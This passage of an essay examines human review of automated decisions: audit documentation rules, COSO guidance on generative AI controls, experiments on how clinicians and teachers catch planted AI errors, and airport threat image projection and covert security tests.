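The obvious complaint about the audit rules is that they turn review into paperwork. If a signature proves nothing, reviewers must leave other evidence, such as notes, ticks, saved screenshots and meeting minutes, and producing it becomes the job. In the directors' guide on Mondaq, the lawyers say the annual audit "costs a fortune" and attribute the forms, document requests and auditors' extra caution to the audit firms' fear of a bad inspection. The subject was troublesome enough that a body for the audit profession and a foundation for financial executives paid for a study of it, which Fogarty, Beasley and Prawitt (2020) published as *Perspectives on Management Review Controls*.

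The complaint is partly justified. In the accounts office, one minute of notes on each of 10,000 invoices would take 167 hours a month, slightly more than one clerk works. If the office doesn't hire another clerk, the notes take time from the three minutes meant for reading. The notes can also be as uninformative as the signatures they replace, like the operators' logs that Bainbridge distrusted.

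The rules require less evidence than companies and auditors often produce. Under AS 2201, the evidence should grow with the risk, and auditors needn't test redundant controls. They can test the controls of a small company with informal records by combining enquiry with observation or re-performance. The guidance on generative AI discussed below is similar, describing the goal as "traceability, not paperwork". In the accounts office, this could mean that clerks write notes only on invoices they query. If they query 3% of invoices, the notes take five hours a month instead of 167, and the software can automatically log which documents a clerk opened.

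I find a different reply more persuasive, which is that the sign-off rule itself discourages paperwork. A column of initials is the easiest paperwork for a company to produce, and the PCAOB's staff give it little weight. An auditor who re-performs a review needs the reviewer to have kept the inputs and the result, not to have written a long explanation.

But no wording in a standard will remove the fear of inspection. An audit partner who expects an inspector to read the file in two years has every reason to ask the client for one more screenshot, and the client pays for it. The inspection figures don't help settle whether the effort is worthwhile, because they count audits with too little evidence, not errors that reviewers caught. The PCAOB has begun to ask whether its own rules are worthwhile. In 2026 its new chair, Jim Logothetis, told staff to prepare a request for comment on QC 1000,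 its delayed standard on quality control inside audit firms, including which requirements might be unnecessary, according to Mondaq's *PCAOB Requests Public Comment On Strategic Priorities In First Open Meeting* (2026).

More documentation would not have helped Citibank. The manual already contained the right instruction, and a fuller file on the three-person approval would have recorded the same wrong belief in more detail.

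### When the control is a generative AI model

Auditors treat automated controls as lower risk because a program handles the same input the same way each time. A generative AI model may give a different answer to the same question, and its supplier can update it without any action by the user. That is a problem for the main American framework for internal control, published by the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), a joint body of five accounting, auditing and finance associations. Companies use the framework to assess their controls, and AS 2201 requires the auditor to use the same framework as management.

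COSO (2026) announced its guidance on 23 February. *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (Emett, Eulerich and colleagues, 2026) keeps the framework but changes what companies should do under it. Under the guidance, companies should treat a model's output as a claim that needs evidence, and match the amount of human checking to the risk. The people who can change the model's settings should not approve its output.

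The most useful part is a definition of reliance. Suppose an AI model matches accounting entries to their supporting documents. If a manager approves the entries after looking only at the model's output, the company is relying on the model and must keep the kind of evidence auditors expect for any important control, including the prompt, configuration and model version. If an employee rematches all or a sample of the entries and documents the result, the company is not relying on the model and can keep less evidence.

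By this definition, a person who reads only what the model produced adds a signature but no evidence. Much of what companies call a human in the loop fits this description. According to ProPublica's account, Cigna's medical directors would have been relying entirely on PxDx.

Counting a sample as non-reliance seems generous, though. If the model makes 10,000 matches and a clerk repeats 60 of them without finding an error, the true error rate could still be nearly 5% at the usual 95% confidence level, leaving almost 500 wrong matches among the rest. For those 9,940, the company still relies on the model and on an inference from 60 cases, which may be adequate when the sums are small.

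The guidance also includes an example of software that posts a reconciliation automatically if the model's confidence is above a tested threshold and sends the rest to a person. The reviewer sees only the doubtful cases and so can't catch mistakes the model makes with high confidence. Emett and colleagues warn that these models can be "confidently wrong". They ask for sampling after any change to the threshold and for staff to redo reconciliations by hand from time to time. They also suggest measuring how often people override the system. A company would use the manual checks to tell whether a low override rate means the system is accurate or reviewers are missing its errors.

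In one of their illustrative cases, a traditional management review caught an AI error. A model recorded a company's expected bills each month from the pattern of past invoices. When a supplier switched from monthly to quarterly billing, the model stopped recording the expense, although the company was still incurring it. Staff found the gap at the end of the month when they compared actual costs with expected ones. The fix was an alert for changes in billing patterns, a controller's review of the model's logic at each month end, and a threshold above which a person must investigate. The comparison worked because it used an expectation that didn't come from the model. Citibank's reviewers also had an independent expectation but didn't use it.

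The PCAOB has moved more slowly. Its latest technology rules concern auditors who analyse large amounts of electronic data, and apply to audits of fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, according to the Federal Register. CalCPA, the California accountants' society, points out that the rules do not cover AI specifically. In the PCAOB's 2026 request for comment on its priorities, board member George Botic invited views on updating the audit standards for AI. In September, the PCAOB's Logothetis argued that AI can do only part of an auditor's job and will make accounting stronger (Hood, 2026, *PCAOB's Logothetis*). The board had revised its agendas for new standards and research by 1 October (Hagy, 2026, *PCAOB updates agenda after comment period*).

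The Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the PCAOB, isn't hurrying either. Ho reports in *SEC Staff Eye AI Reminders, Not Prescriptive Rules, for Financial Reporting* that its accounting staff planned no prescriptive rules on AI for the time being, though they might issue reminders about appropriate use. The staff cited the speed of change, which is a reasonable concern because a rule about one generation of models could be out of date before it took effect.

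Delay in setting an AI standard hurts auditors and their clients. Fieldguide, which sells software to audit firms, notes that the lack of a standard has already led to public concern about "regulating by inspection", in which auditors would learn what counts as an adequate review of a model's output from inspectors' criticism of audits they had already signed.

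## Experiments on experts who check AI advice

An audit standard for AI output will have to assume a rate at which qualified people spot a model's mistakes. A bank can't measure that rate from its own records, because the mistakes its reviewers missed look like correct decisions. Experimenters plant the mistakes themselves, so they can measure the rate and test whether professionals do better than the students in Skitka's simulator. Since 2023, several research groups have run such experiments on doctors and teachers.

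### Radiologists and an invented AI

Radiologists sort mammograms into BI-RADS categories, a standard scale on which 1 and 2 are benign and 4 and 5 suggest cancer. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested category that the radiologists believed was from an AI system, but the researchers had made up the suggestions. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

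| Reader | Correct when the suggestion was correct | Correct when the suggestion was wrong | Errors in 40 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | about 15.3 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | about 14.3 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | about 11.5 |
| The suggestions alone | 100% | 0% | 12 |

The third column is the catch rate. It more than doubles with experience, but even the most experienced group missed over half of the wrong suggestions. The last column applies the review formula from the first section and assumes that the second column holds for the 28 correct suggestions. On that reckoning, only the most experienced radiologists improved on the invented AI, by half an error in 40 images. (This is a strict count, because it treats a rating one category away from the right one as an error.)

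Losses in hospitals should be smaller. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, that 12 wrong suggestions in 40 is far above the error rate of systems in clinical use, and that no patient depended on the answers. Rarer errors wouldn't necessarily be easier to catch, though. Both percentages come from readers who saw a suggestion, so neither shows how accurate radiologists are unaided.

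One experiment suggests that expertise can completely protect a reviewer from wrong AI advice. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI markings. In some scans, the software had marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, a dangerous bulge in an artery. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI but in only 7 of 30 with it. Moderately experienced readers fell from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19.

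Each group had only thirty readings, but the difference from mammography has a plausible explanation. A reader can inspect the one artery that the software marked, and a specialist will recognise a harmless variant on sight. A reader who is given a category for a whole mammogram has no particular spot to inspect.

Marks don't help readers find cancers that the software fails to mark. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking experiment in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the AI. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that they also looked at these images less. These are errors of omission, like those of Skitka's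 students, who missed unannounced events, and a rule to check every prompt would not prevent them.

The experiments with planted errors test cases in which the AI is wrong, but readers working with a good system can do better overall. Sánchez also covers a Swedish screening trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported reading or standard reading by two radiologists. The AI-supported arm detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the standard arm, with 44% less reading work. Cancers that surfaced between screening rounds were no more common in the AI-supported arm.

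### Heart sounds from a failing machine

Dratsch's invented AI was wrong at a steady rate. A real system might work well for months and then fail because of a technical fault or a change in its input data. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) simulated such a failure in a randomised experiment, *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, published in npj Digital Medicine in November.

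The study's 48 "physicians" were 18 final-year medical students, 19 resident doctors and 11 experienced doctors. Each listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified them as normal or abnormal, with an AI verdict on the screen. The researchers told them that the AI had reached 96% accuracy in validation, but it got nine of the first ten recordings right, six of the second ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the researchers also showed the sound wave of a different recording, as an extra clue that something had broken. Participants could replay each recording as often as they liked.

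The participants' accuracy fell from about 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Every AI verdict in the last block was wrong, so participants caught 58% of the AI's errors, compared with the 50% they would have caught by tossing a coin. Half of the participants gave an answer before they saw the AI's, and the accuracy of those first answers did not decline, so the recordings had not become harder.

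Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned without prompting that the AI had got worse. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed a change. Years of experience made no difference to the results, though 11 experienced doctors are too few to rule out a modest advantage.

Schlicker and colleagues propose two tests of successful oversight. In the first, the person and the AI together should beat the AI alone. In the second, they should at least do no worse than the person alone. Participants failed the first test in the first block, where they scored below the AI's 90%. In the other three blocks they beat the AI but failed the second test because they fell below unaided human accuracy. A hospital would have to choose a test in advance, based on what it would do without the review. If it would run the AI unsupervised, the first test is the relevant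 one.

The AI's performance declined more steeply than it would in most real faults, and every participant completed the blocks in the same order. Participants also faced little fatigue or time pressure, both of which would probably make a fault harder to spot on a ward.

### Teachers with the answer key

Heart sounds are hard to interpret, so a doctor who is unsure has some reason to defer. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) used a task with an answer that was easy to work out. The researchers showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with five answer elements, a list marking each element as correct or incorrect, and a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. For some teachers, four elements were correct, so the fair mark was 8 and the proposal was too harsh. For the others, only one was correct, so the fair mark was 2 and the proposal was too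 lenient. The researchers randomly attributed the proposal to a colleague or to an AI grading system, and each teacher then entered a mark.

| Proposed mark | Average distance from the fair mark, "colleague" label | Average distance, "AI" label |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.39 | 1.59 |
| Too lenient (5 instead of 2) | about 1.9 | about 1.8 |

After adjustment for the teachers' characteristics, the AI label widened the distance for harsh marks by 0.30 points, or 22%. The label made no significant difference for lenient marks.

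The teachers' failure to fully correct their "colleagues" is at least as striking as the difference between the labels. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be three points off. On average, the teachers removed only about half of a harsh error and about a third of a lenient one, regardless of who had supposedly made it. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice impaired physicians' diagnoses about equally whether it came from an AI or a human expert. Much of what researchers call automation bias may be an ordinary reluctance to overturn a decision somebody has already made.

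Some of the distance from the arithmetic may also be deliberate. Several teachers commented that they consider illness, learning difficulties or family circumstances when they mark. That can't explain the gap between the two labels, because the researchers assigned the labels at random.

Teaching experience did not change the effect. It appeared among teachers under 51, those with postgraduate degrees, those in the humanities and those who rated themselves good with technology, and was close to zero among their counterparts. These differences are uncertain because some of the confidence intervals overlap. Even so, the results give schools no reason to think that their most technically confident teachers are the safest choice to supervise a marking system.

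Goulas and colleagues' explanation is weaker than their main result. They argue that teachers let harsh AI marks stand because harshness made the AI seem competent. But they also report that teachers rated the AI's ability below a colleague's in both scenarios, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. The teachers answered the questions about ability only after entering their marks, so some may have been justifying a decision they had already made.

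### Doctors who saw the results

Participants in the heart-sound experiment received no feedback on which of their answers were right. Doctors might do better if they could see what happened to their patients. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested this in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, two experiments with 105 and 118 doctors recruited online.

Each doctor decided whether to give a drug to 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled 30 of them as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as less sensitive, but the labels were unrelated to the drug's effect. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered with or without the drug. After each decision, the screen showed whether the patient had recovered.

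The doctors followed the labels. In the second experiment they gave the useless drug to 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the others. At the end they rated its effectiveness from 0 to 100, where the right answer was 0. Their ratings averaged 68 for the first group and 47 for the second. An earlier version of the task with members of the public had produced the same pattern.

The doctors' own choices probably made the evidence hard to interpret. On average, a doctor in the second experiment treated 23 or 24 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and saw about 16 of them recover. The same doctor left the other six or seven untreated and saw four or five recover. The recovery rate is the same in both groups, but someone who judges by the number of recoveries after treatment will think the drug works. A reviewer who usually follows a recommendation sees few cases that could show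 it to be wrong.

The doctors knew nothing about the patients except the label, and Vinas and colleagues concede that most physicians learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. The researchers also didn't tell the doctors whether anyone had validated the AI. A warning that it was experimental might have changed the results.

### Judging before seeing the answer

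If people follow a suggestion because they see it before thinking about the case, one remedy is to make them decide first. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which means designing a task so that the user has to think. In the heart-sound experiment, 24 participants classified each recording and rated their confidence before seeing the AI's answer, and could then change their own. The other 24 saw the AI's answer first.

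Judging before seeing the AI's verdict brought no overall improvement. In the last block, where the AI was always wrong, the group that judged first scored 52% and the group that saw the verdict first scored 65%. This 12.5-point difference could easily be due to chance, because each group had only 24 people and scores varied widely, giving a standard error of about 7 points.

The first answers of those who judged first stayed just as accurate while their final answers got worse, so they must have abandoned many correct answers. They also became less confident in their first answers as the AI deteriorated. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the advertised 96% led participants to doubt themselves rather than the AI.

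Given that figure, the doubt was reasonable. Suppose a doctor is right 80% of the time alone and believes the AI is right 96% of the time. The question has only two answers, so when they disagree, one of them must be right. If their errors are unrelated, the AI would be right and the doctor wrong in 0.96 × 0.20 = 19.2% of cases, and the reverse would happen in 0.04 × 0.80 = 3.2%. The AI would therefore be right in six out of seven disagreements, so it is sensible for the doctor to defer to it. Making the doctor think harder about the heart sound does not correct a false belief about the AI's accuracy.

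Schlicker and colleagues had expected judging first to help because of earlier research. They cite *To Trust or to Think* (2021), in which Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos reported that cognitive forcing can reduce overreliance on AI, and a 2025 paper in which de Jong and colleagues reported that partial explanations reduced it. Those findings may be compatible with Schlicker and colleagues' result. Forcing should help people who would otherwise accept a suggestion without forming a view. The participants who saw the AI's verdict first did no worse than the others, so they seem to have listened and judged anyway, which would leave little careless acceptance for forcing to reduce.

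Requiring reviewers to give their own answer before they see the AI's would probably help most where they tend to skip cases entirely, as Cigna's medical directors reportedly did, and where they have a realistic idea of how good the system is. It may also help preserve their skill, as Schlicker and colleagues suggest, but each case would take longer.

### Warnings and training

*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments that tested warnings on students and online recruits, not clinicians. Participants classified pictures of invented tissue samples by whether they contained more dark or light cells. People working alone made few mistakes. A simulated AI gave correct advice on 50 of the first 60 samples and wrong advice on the other 10, which all had the same mixture of cells. The researchers switched it off for the last 25 samples.

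The table gives the error rates on the mixture that the AI always got wrong. The figures for the second experiment are averages across two versions of the task.

| Experiment | What participants heard about the AI | Errors with the AI on | Errors after it was off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 students) | 20% of its advice is wrong | 13% | 7% |
| | 80% of its advice is correct | 20% | 13% |
| | Nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
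| 2 (198 recruits) | AI can be biased and make errors | 17% | about 14% |
| | No warning | about 30% | about 28% |
| 3 (243 recruits) | AI can be biased and make errors | 32% | 15% |
| | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| | Warned, but worked without AI | 4% | 6% |

The first two experiments look encouraging, but in the third, the same general warning as in the second made almost no difference while the AI was giving advice. Both groups with the AI made errors on about a third of these samples, compared with 4% for people working alone. Vicente and Matute still see a benefit after the AI stopped giving advice, because the warned group then did not differ significantly from people who had never used it. But the warned group did not differ significantly from the unwarned group either, so this is weak evidence.

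The wording of the first experiment's messages may matter less than it seems. "20% wrong" and "80% correct" describe the same AI, and the difference between the groups given these messages was not significant. The only significant difference was with people who received no message, and it appeared only in the second half of the AI-assisted phase.

Most participants knew that the AI made mistakes. In the third experiment, more than 80% of those who used it said they had detected errors. On average they estimated its error rate at about 20%, close to the true 17%. As in Skitka's experiment, people can know that a system fails and still not recognise a particular failure when it happens.

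Sánchez describes a trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. The researchers gave half of them a language model's suggestions with serious errors in three of six cases, and this half reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered suggestions. The course did not make the physicians immune to bad advice, but the trial can't show whether it helped, because every participant had taken it. The lesson that worked for some of Skitka's students was narrower and dealt with the particular errors they were about to meet.

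### Explanations

Software designers often propose that an AI should explain its advice so that the reviewer can see where it went wrong. Romeo and Conti (2026), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 studies published between 2015 and 2025 and concluded that explanations can make a system more acceptable to its users but often don't improve their decisions or reduce automation bias. The effort that users put into verifying the advice helped more. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2025) reviewed saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced an AI's output. It similarly found that the AI's accuracy strongly affected how well people did, while the features of the explanation had surprisingly little impact.

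One reason for these disappointing results, according to Sánchez, is that software usually produces an explanation after the prediction, as an approximation that may not match the computation behind the answer. Two methods can give contradictory explanations of the same prediction. A fluent explanation may persuade a doctor without helping them tell a right answer from a wrong one.

Sánchez suggests that assistance works best when the clinician can check it easily. In colonoscopy, software highlights a spot on the bowel wall for the doctor to examine. In one trial of 685 patients, this raised the share of examinations that found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, from 40.4% to 54.8%. Checking a proposed diagnosis, by contrast, takes much the same reasoning as reaching one. In a trial of 50 physicians, those with access to GPT-4, since overtaken by newer models, scored 76% on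 difficult written cases and those without it 74%, while the model alone scored 92%. The trial did not measure why access helped so little, but its researchers suggest that some physicians dismissed correct suggestions that went against their first impression. That would be disuse, and a warning about AI errors might make it worse.

An explanation should therefore be more useful if it points to evidence the reviewer can look up, such as a line in the patient's notes or a marked spot on a scan. This is still a hypothesis, and the Greek teachers' results are evidence against a strong version of it. The teachers could check the proposed mark by counting to five, but most of the error often remained.

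### Colonoscopy without the AI

The reviewer's catch rate also depends on a skill that may fade if the machine does most of the work. The best-known evidence is a study of four Polish endoscopy centres that Budzyń and colleagues published in Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology in 2025. According to Sánchez's summary, they looked only at colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors had performed without AI, and compared the three months before the centres introduced AI detection with the three months after.

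Before the change, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations, or 28.4%. Afterwards they found one in 145 of 648, or 22.4%. At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 184 of those 648 patients, or about 39 more. The drop remained after statistical adjustment for other factors.

The study didn't randomly assign doctors or patients, so it can't establish the obvious explanation for the decline, that a few months with AI prompts had made the doctors worse at searching for themselves. Detection may already have been falling, or may vary with the season. The mix of patients may also have changed. If the doctors began to use the AI on patients they thought most likely to have adenomas, there would have been fewer adenomas to find in the examinations without it, and the detection rate would have dropped with no loss of skill. A three-month window also can't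 show whether the decline lasts. Sánchez calls the result an early signal, and a search of four databases up to August 2026 found no other direct study of lost skill.

Two of the experiments above bear indirectly on the question. Over 40 recordings, the heart-sound participants became less confident in their unaided judgement but no less accurate. Vicente and Matute's unwarned participants kept making the AI's characteristic mistake after it was turned off, in 24% of cases, compared with 6% for people who had never used it. They had learned an error rather than lost a skill, but a supervisor who saw only their falling accuracy couldn't tell which had happened.

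Even if doctors did lose skill, that alone wouldn't mean the AI was not worth using. In the trial of 685 patients, it raised detection by 14 percentage points, more than twice the six points that the Polish doctors lost when it was off. This is only a rough comparison because the populations differ. The loss would matter most when the software is unavailable or misses something, which is when the doctor is supposed to be the safeguard.

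A stronger study would randomly assign some centres to start using the AI a year later than others and have every doctor perform a fixed number of examinations without it throughout the study. Any hospital could do the second part alone to learn its doctors' unaided detection rate.

### The reviewer's instructions and powers

The researchers varied the quality of the advice, its label, its timing or the message that came with it, but not the reviewer's job. Participants had the final say on each case. A real reviewer may need permission to disagree, as Michigan's consultants once proposed for fraud examiners. The heart-sound participants also had no time limit, while Cigna's doctors reportedly averaged 1.2 seconds per claim.

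The participants also had no power over the system itself. In the heart-sound experiment, they were asked only whether a recording was normal, not whether the AI was fit to use. The six who noticed that it was failing could lower their trust rating, but they had no way to report a fault or switch the AI off. In the terms of the first section, they had full power over each case, but they were not asked to escalate anything and had nobody to escalate to.

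Instructions could well fail in an experiment, as Skitka's order to verify did, but that order gave her students no criterion for deciding when the aid had become unreliable.

A more definite instruction for the heart-sound participants might have been "judge first, and report the system if it contradicts you six times in ten". The table shows how often that rule would have led a doctor to report the system, again assuming the doctor is right 80% of the time without the AI and makes errors unrelated to the AI's.

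| AI accuracy | Expected disagreements in ten recordings | Chance that the rule triggers |
|---|---|---|
| 96% (as advertised) | 2.2 | 1% |
| 60% | 4.4 | 24% |
| 50% | 5.0 | 38% |
| 0% | 8.0 | 97% |

The rule would almost always have caught the total failure, which only one participant in eight mentioned unprompted, and would rarely have raised a false alarm. With only ten recordings it often misses milder faults, but a hospital that pooled the disagreements of all its doctors would detect those too. Having doctors judge first would then be useful even if it never improved a diagnosis, because it records what they thought before the AI answered. Schlicker and colleagues recommend that hospitals and developers monitor systems at this level, and Sánchez proposes tracking how often clinicians and AI disagree.

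None of these experiments compared professionals who had such a rule with professionals who were only asked for their answer. One of the researchers behind the teacher study complained in Monash University's *AI blind spot* (2026) that whether human oversight works "tends to get assumed instead of being tested". The same is true of which instructions make it work.

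## Fake threats in airport X-ray screening

The researchers in the last section planted errors only during an experiment, but many airports plant fake threats every day. Their X-ray machines insert pictures of guns, knives and bombs into the scans of passengers' bags and record whether the screener notices. Screening is difficult in the same way as checking a good automated control, because there is almost always nothing wrong, although a screener at a conventional machine is examining a picture rather than reviewing an automated decision.

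### Misses rise when targets are rare

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for tools in cluttered pictures of overlapping, semi-transparent objects, a rough imitation of X-rayed luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

The obvious remedy is to give people more to find. Wolfe and colleagues tried a version of it, in which some tools appeared often and others hardly ever. It didn't help, and the volunteers missed 52% of the very rare ones. What seems to count is how often each kind of target turns up, rather than how often there is something to find. Data from a mobile game called Airport Scanner point the same way. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*,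 players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared in more than 1% of bags but only 27% of those that appeared in less than 0.15%. (The rarest items may also have been unfamiliar, or harder to see.)

Trained screeners also detect threats better when threats are common. In *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) gave new screeners five sets of images, with threats common in the fourth set and rare in the others. The screeners did better on the fourth set, and Hopkin notes in *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* that the improvement carried over to the fifth.

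*Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes a study in which researchers slipped 50 cases with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal mammography screening over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one sitting, they missed 12%. The rarity of cancer in normal screening may not explain all of that gap, because the six readers also knew they were in a study and that no patient would be called back based on their readings.

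Few attempts to stop people from missing rare targets have worked. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists seven that Wolfe's group tried, including having people work in pairs and making them answer more slowly. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection of rare targets, and they also increased false alarms.

### How threat image projection works

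Threat image projection, or TIP, is how airports add targets. Schwaninger and Wales trace the idea, which is older than airport screening, to a 1964 remark by the psychologist Donald Broadbent about radar monitors and industrial inspectors. The US aviation regulator introduced TIP at checkpoints in 2000, hoping to make screeners more diligent and to keep a record of their responses, according to Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000).

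Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, describe the procedure at one European airport:

1. The airport loads a library of about 1,000 stored threat images onto the machines. Some 600 to 650 show bombs and the rest show guns, knives and other items, each object from four angles.
2. The machine picks an image at random and merges it into the scan of a real passenger's bag. It did this for 2.9% of bags, or about one in 34.
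3. The screener, who knows that TIP is running but not on which bags, either clears the bag or presses a button to report a threat.
4. The machine responds at once. If the threat was fake, it removes the image and the screener looks at the real bag again. If there was no fake, an officer searches the bag. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, add that a screener who lets a fake go by gets a message about the miss.
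5. The machine logs the result under the screener's name. Airports typically add up each screener's results every half-year as a hit rate, which is the catch rate for planted threats.

Under EU rules, screeners at many airports who fall below a minimum hit rate must get extra training and pass a test before they return to the screen. The records can also inform staffing. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss security research centre, cites a study of TIP data in which detection fell after ten minutes when the workload was high. The EU limits screeners to 20 minutes at a time, although the dissertation *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* says that little is known about how performance changes during a session.

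TIP directly addresses the seventh question about review scope, which is who checks the reviewer. It also helps with the second, because each fake threat a screener misses shows them what a threat looks like. Uber's managers had hours of video but seldom watched it, and they had nothing comparable to TIP.

### Does TIP improve detection, or only measure it?

The average hit rate at the European airport rose over the four years that Buser and colleagues studied, from below 90% in the earlier half-years. They suggest that the screeners may have become more skilled or grown used to the fakes, or that the airport may have chosen or trained them better. Every screener worked with TIP, so the data can't show how well they would have done without it.

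The third explanation looks weaker given how rarely screeners see each image. An average screener saw 345 fakes per half-year, or 690 a year, from two libraries of about 1,000 images each. At that rate, each image appears roughly once every three years, which leaves little chance to memorise it. But screeners who work more hours will see each image more often, and colleagues can describe unusual ones to each other.

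The laboratory results only partly support TIP. Targets appeared far more often than one bag in 34 in the bursts that helped Wolfe's searchers. Knives made up about 15% of one of the airport's libraries, so a screener on that machine would see a fake knife in about one bag in 230, which is still rare by the standard of the 2005 experiment. In a breast-screening experiment, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, planted cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each image.

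There is better evidence that TIP scores reflect how well screeners catch real items. The European airport also sent auditors through its checkpoints with real prohibited items, and Buser and colleagues matched 1,184 of these covert tests with the TIP records of the screeners involved. Screeners with a TIP hit rate one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of catching the real item. But the average catch rate in the covert tests was 79%, lower than the TIP scores. An airport can use TIP to compare screeners, or one year with another, but shouldn't expect a screener with a score of 90% to stop 90% of real weapons.

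### Unrealistic fakes and punitive scores

Some of the fake threats look unrealistic. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 screeners rate 600 TIP images from their own airport. The screeners found visible flaws in 24% of the images, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, and judged the scenario unrealistic in 26%, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Overall, 34% of the images had at least one of these problems, but the rate was 65% for trays of loose items and 8% for bags. Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that TIP still serves its purpose but warn that screeners might learn to look for the flaws instead of the weapons.

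A library also holds only the threats that somebody thought to include. The European airport replaced at least 10% of its images each year, and at that minimum rate, replacing them all would take about a decade. If people adjust to the frequency of each kind of target, as the 2005 experiment suggests, a thousand fakes of familiar bombs may do little to help screeners detect a bomb of a new design.

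Some airports reward or penalise screeners for their TIP scores, but Buser and colleagues' figures give reason for caution. They measured the scores' reliability, which is the share of the differences between people's scores that reflects real differences between the people. Test specialists recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for somebody. In the last half-year of the data, reaching 0.8 took 324 fakes per screener, and 82% of the screeners had seen fewer. The number required had roughly doubled since the first half-year because scores had bunched up near the top, leaving smaller differences between screeners.

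The score is also a flawed target because it ignores false alarms. A screener who sent every bag for a hand search would score 100%. In the terms of the review formula, the airport measures the catch rate but not the false correction rate. Some airports could measure both by showing screeners complete stored images of bags, some with a threat and some without.

### Testing with real objects

Covert tests also check the rest of the checkpoint. In June 2015, ABC News reported that undercover investigators working for the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had carried mock explosives or banned weapons through American checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts (Fishel, Thomas and colleagues, *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports*, 2015). DHS is the parent of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs the checkpoints.

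A catch rate of 3 in 70 is about 4%, and with that sample the true rate was probably between 1.5% and 12%. The inspector general, John Roth, told Congress that the testers were auditors without special training and that the results were consistent across eight airports. Roth (2015) blamed technology, procedures and human error, and said his team had found "layers of security simply missing".

Screeners scored about 90% on TIP, while an agency scored 4% on covert tests. The figures come from different airports and years, but most of the gap is probably due to what each test covers. TIP tests only whether a person looking at a scan notices a threat in it. A checkpoint passes a covert test only if every step works. Suppose screeners flag 88% of bags that contain a weapon, and the officers who open those bags find it 70% of the time. Then the checkpoint stops 62% of weapons in bags. If testers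 carry half their weapons on the body, where scanners and pat-downs find 30%, the overall rate is 46%. This hypothetical rate is still far above 4%, which fits Roth's statement that whole layers had failed.

The tester also chooses how hard to make a covert test. At the European airport, the odds of catching an item in the tests rated most complex were about an eighth of the odds in the simplest. (The airport's quality team reviewed those ratings after each test, when it already knew the result, so the contrast may be somewhat exaggerated.)

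The TSA's head argued in October 2015 that officers had repeatedly shown in annual evaluations that they had the knowledge and skill for the job. According to Government Executive (2015), he blamed the problem on a disproportionate focus on efficiency, including shorter waits for passengers. If he was right, a skills test would have missed the problem, because managers had put shorter waits ahead of screening time.

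Another reason to run covert tests alongside TIP is that a screener who has only ever seen fake threats may treat the message "no fake image present" as an all-clear and stop looking carefully at a bag that holds a real weapon.

### What later covert tests found

The public knows less about the later American tests. DHS OIG (2017), the inspector general's office, listed vulnerabilities in screener performance, equipment and procedures in the unclassified summary of its 2017 checkpoint tests, but gave no failure rate. International Airport Review reported that an ABC News source put the rate at around 80%. The office's tests of checked baggage, summarised in *Vulnerabilities Continue to Exist in TSA's Checked Baggage Screening* (2022), also found problems, but it released no figures. The TSA also runs its own covert tests, and GAO (2019), the congressional watchdog, noted that the TSA had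 found deficiencies in that process in 2015.

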